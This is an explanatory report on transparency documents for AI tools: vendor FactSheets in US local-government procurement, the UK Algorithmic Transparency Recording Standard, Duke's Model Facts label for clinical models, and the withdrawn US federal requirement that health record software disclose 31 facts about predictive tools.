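Several questions deal with problems a buyer would face later. Vendors have to state whether they obtained all their training data legally, because an agency could lose a product to a copyright claim. They explain how the agency can monitor performance after installation and report biased results. They also state whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency may read the study. The agency should get that answer before it signs, because it has less influence over the vendor afterwards.

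The sample answers, for IBM's audio classifier, are a poor guide to how much detail vendors should give. One reports testing "in X,Y,Z conditions", and the answer about reporting bias describes graphs of "transit performance", which is unrelated to classifying sounds.

When the FactSheet came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained that vendors are supposed to complete it during procurement. The GovAI Coalition also offers standard contract clauses, and one of its guides tells agencies to give both documents to their purchasing team. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains that some agencies may write the FactSheet into their procurement requirements, while others may request it in early conversations. Vendors must also complete one to join the Coalition. The Coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed FactSheets, so agencies can look at products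 before contacting anyone.

The GovAI Coalition grew from more than 150 member agencies in March 2024 to more than 850 by August 2025, according to its slides. Members don't necessarily use the form, but Kuehnert and colleagues report that more than 300 public organisations and hundreds of vendors do. Even so, vendors had submitted only 39 completed FactSheets to the Coalition by October 2025. Agencies may hold many others in their own files, where other buyers can't see them.

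### What vendors tell their buyers

Kuehnert and colleagues read all 39 FactSheets and scored each one from 1 to 3 on how much it disclosed, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors did best at describing their product's purpose and limits, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", and another described its data as "collected with proprietary methods". Ten more FactSheets identified the kind of data, such as old permit applications from city departments, but rarely where it came from or whom it represented.

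The FactSheets are less useful to a buyer on testing. Twenty-one contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. No vendor reported results from a public dataset, so an agency couldn't use the reported results to compare two products. Some vendors answered the question about performance with a business benefit, such as a 70 to 90% reduction in report-writing time. A city would want to know this, but also how many of the faster reports contained mistakes.

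The interviews help explain the gaps. Many vendors saw the FactSheet as a chance to advertise, especially since the registry may be where a customer first sees their product. They also worried that competitors could get their answers through public records requests. And many had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what was in its training data, which puts them in much the same position as Carmen's bank under the EU's rules. Several interviewees suggested adding a standard list of common models to the form, which would at least spare vendors from guessing.

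Agencies didn't all want the same things either. An AI programme manager in a large city said she was always thinking about training data and the risks to women and people of color. A finance specialist in a much smaller city didn't care how the software worked, only whether it solved the problem. Public buyers therefore include at least two kinds of reader, and a single set of open questions lets vendors write for the less demanding kind.

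Two experts in AI governance scored the FactSheets, so the scores show whether the information was there, not whether purchasing staff could have used it. The researchers were also volunteers within the Coalition. The vendors who submitted FactSheets to it may be more open than most, in which case other vendors' documentation probably has larger gaps.

Agencies use the documents mostly to start a conversation. One public employee said a vendor gave imperfect but honest answers because it felt safe in the relationship. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend building on this use and not relying on FactSheets alone to certify quality. They suggest adding trials, independent audits and ways for agencies to share their experience of a product. An early plan for the GovAI Coalition's registry included agencies' reports of their experience, which could be more informative than anything the vendor writes.

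This seems right, although a conversation only helps if the agency knows what to ask. If a vendor reports "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" for a chatbot that answers residents' questions, the agency could ask how many questions the vendor used, who wrote them, and what the chatbot did with the other 10%. The contract could then require a minimum result on questions from the agency's own residents. Nobody has measured how often a FactSheet leads an agency to do this, or to reject a product.

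### A public record for UK citizens

Unlike a city choosing a vendor, residents usually can't turn down a tool that a government department has decided to use. They can ask about it, object to it, or appeal against a decision, but only if they know the tool exists.

The UK government consulted the public before it settled on a template. In 2021 the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the research company BritainThinks held workshops with a few dozen people. Most knew little about how public bodies use algorithms, so the organisers explained the subject before discussing examples from policing, parking and recruitment. Participants wanted to first see a short description of the tool, the reason for using it and a contact for questions. They thought the technical details should be public too, mainly for experts, journalists and others who wanted to look further. They expected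 more direct notice of a tool's use when it could seriously affect someone.

The resulting standard has two tiers, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The first is a plain-language summary for the general public. The second gives experts details on who is responsible for the tool, why they chose it, what data it uses, what its risks are, how staff review its output, and how people can appeal. Officials fill in both tiers on one spreadsheet template.

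In the appeals field, officials answer the question that a job-seeker raised in the study by Schmude and colleagues. Officials can answer it because they work for the body that uses the tool.

The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that the standard uses "algorithmic tool" as a deliberately broad term to help non-experts understand. The term covers products built in-house and products bought from a company. A resident who wants to know what software helped decide her case doesn't first have to work out whether it counts as AI.

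The UK government had published 125 records by the spring of 2026, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Departments had met a commitment to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools they had identified as in scope by March of that year. Estonia has translated the standard and tried it out.

The commitment left out the public bodies associated with departments, some of which deal directly with citizens. The standard is mandatory only for central government, so police forces and local councils don't have to publish records, even though policing and parking were two of the workshops' three examples. Someone who gets a parking fine from a council's automated system may find no published record of that system.

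The 125 records are evidence that officials complete the template, but not that citizens read it. The workshops are also weak evidence about readers, because organisers were there to explain the subject and participants were considering what they would like to see. Someone whose application was rejected might not think to look for a record. Departments could find out whether citizens read the records by counting visits to each one and questions sent to its contact address. They could also link to the record in every decision letter, which would be closer to the direct notice that participants wanted.

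### One page for a clinician

The Model Facts label began with a question about a model built at Duke to predict, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The team that built it wanted clinicians to use it to start early conversations with high-risk patients about the goals of their care. At a hospital meeting, someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

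Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, describe how using a model for the wrong decision could harm patients. An earlier pneumonia model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital used such a model to decide who needed intensive care, it might deny these patients the treatment that was keeping them alive.

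The team therefore put the main facts about its mortality model on one page, including a warning not to use it to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit their care. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* reports that colleagues' comments led to several revisions. Sendak and colleagues then proposed a general form, the Model Facts label, with a structure like that of the labels on food and medicines:

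1. The model's name, version and location.
2. A summary of the model.
3. How it calculates the risk score.
4. Validation and performance.
5. Uses and directions.
6. Warnings.
7. Other information, with links to publications.

The example fact sheet is for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It warns clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation, and not to let the model assign treatment automatically. These warnings are easy to apply at a bedside because a clinician knows which ward the patient is in and whether sepsis has already occurred.

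Performance is harder to present. Developers often report the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Sendak and colleagues point out that this figure doesn't depend on how common the condition is, so a clinician who receives an alert can't use it to decide what to do.

Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it flags 160 of them and 80 others, so two alerts in three are correct. On a ward where only 20 of 1,000 develop it, it flags 16 of them and 98 others, so about one alert in seven is correct. The AUC could be identical on both wards, but a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor needs to know the share of correct alerts on her own ward.

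This is one reason each hospital that adopts a model needs a new label with local results. Sendak and colleagues also want a hospital committee to approve the label and the use of the model, much as hospitals already do for medicines. The label therefore takes more work than writing a single page, since someone has to test the model locally and keep the page up to date.

The label's designers said it needed rigorous testing and that hospitals should not adopt it immediately. In 2023 the Duke institute behind the label reported in *Accelerating health system innovation* that it makes Model Facts sheets for its machine learning projects. So the institute still used the label, but the paper gives no figures on how many clinicians read the sheets or whether the sheets reduce misuse of the models.

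Participants interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* said clinicians may ignore or misunderstand even essential information about an AI tool if it is hard to reach or badly organised. They preferred to have it inside the software, available whenever the tool is in use. They also suggested using statistical terms that clinicians already know, such as false positives, instead of developers' jargon.

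### The US rule and its withdrawal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the standards for certifying electronic health record software. In 2023 it added a federal requirement that this software include this kind of information about predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts. ONC wanted clinical users to be able to judge whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, so the rule could reach far more readers than any voluntary label.

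From January 2025, a rule required developers who supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software to make 31 facts about it available to users and to manage its risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's withdrawal, summarises these facts, which include who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining it.

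The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, designed a model card with the rule in mind and released a draft in 2024. The card opens with a summary, directions and warnings, much like the Model Facts label. It then covers funding, bias and maintenance, and gives test results for usefulness, fairness and safety. The coalition intended the card for software companies that had to comply with the rule and for organisations reviewing a product before buying it. Its publication does not show that either group relies on it. Hospitals will still have to choose products after the federal requirement ends, though, so they may still have a use for the card.

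In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed removing it. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The proposal would also have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. In the final rule of October 2026, ONC cut that number to 14 but still withdrew the requirement for the 31 facts. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the change takes effect on 28 December.

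Nonalgorithmic lists the reasons ONC gave in the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. The health department estimates savings of $1.55 billion, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives that figure for the whole package, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

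ONC has a fair point about clinicians. A doctor is unlikely to read 31 facts before responding to an alert, and many of them, such as who funded the tool, wouldn't help with that patient. But most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. If they were right, counting the clinicians who opened the cards during care was the wrong test, because a purchasing committee might read a card once, before the tool is used on thousands of patients, and add little to a count of views.

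Poor presentation may also help explain why few clinicians used the information. ONC could have kept the full list for hospital committees and required a one-page view for clinicians that showed the warnings and the share of alerts that were correct, using facts developers already had to collect.

The FDA's review of medical devices fills only part of the gap, because many of these tools fall outside it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts, require them again whenever a model changes, and monitor the tools themselves. A large hospital group can probably insist on these terms, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to judge the answers. If it asks vendors for the facts without requiring them by contract, it may well get answers like those local governments found in their FactSheets, with a clear description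 of the product's purpose but no test results.
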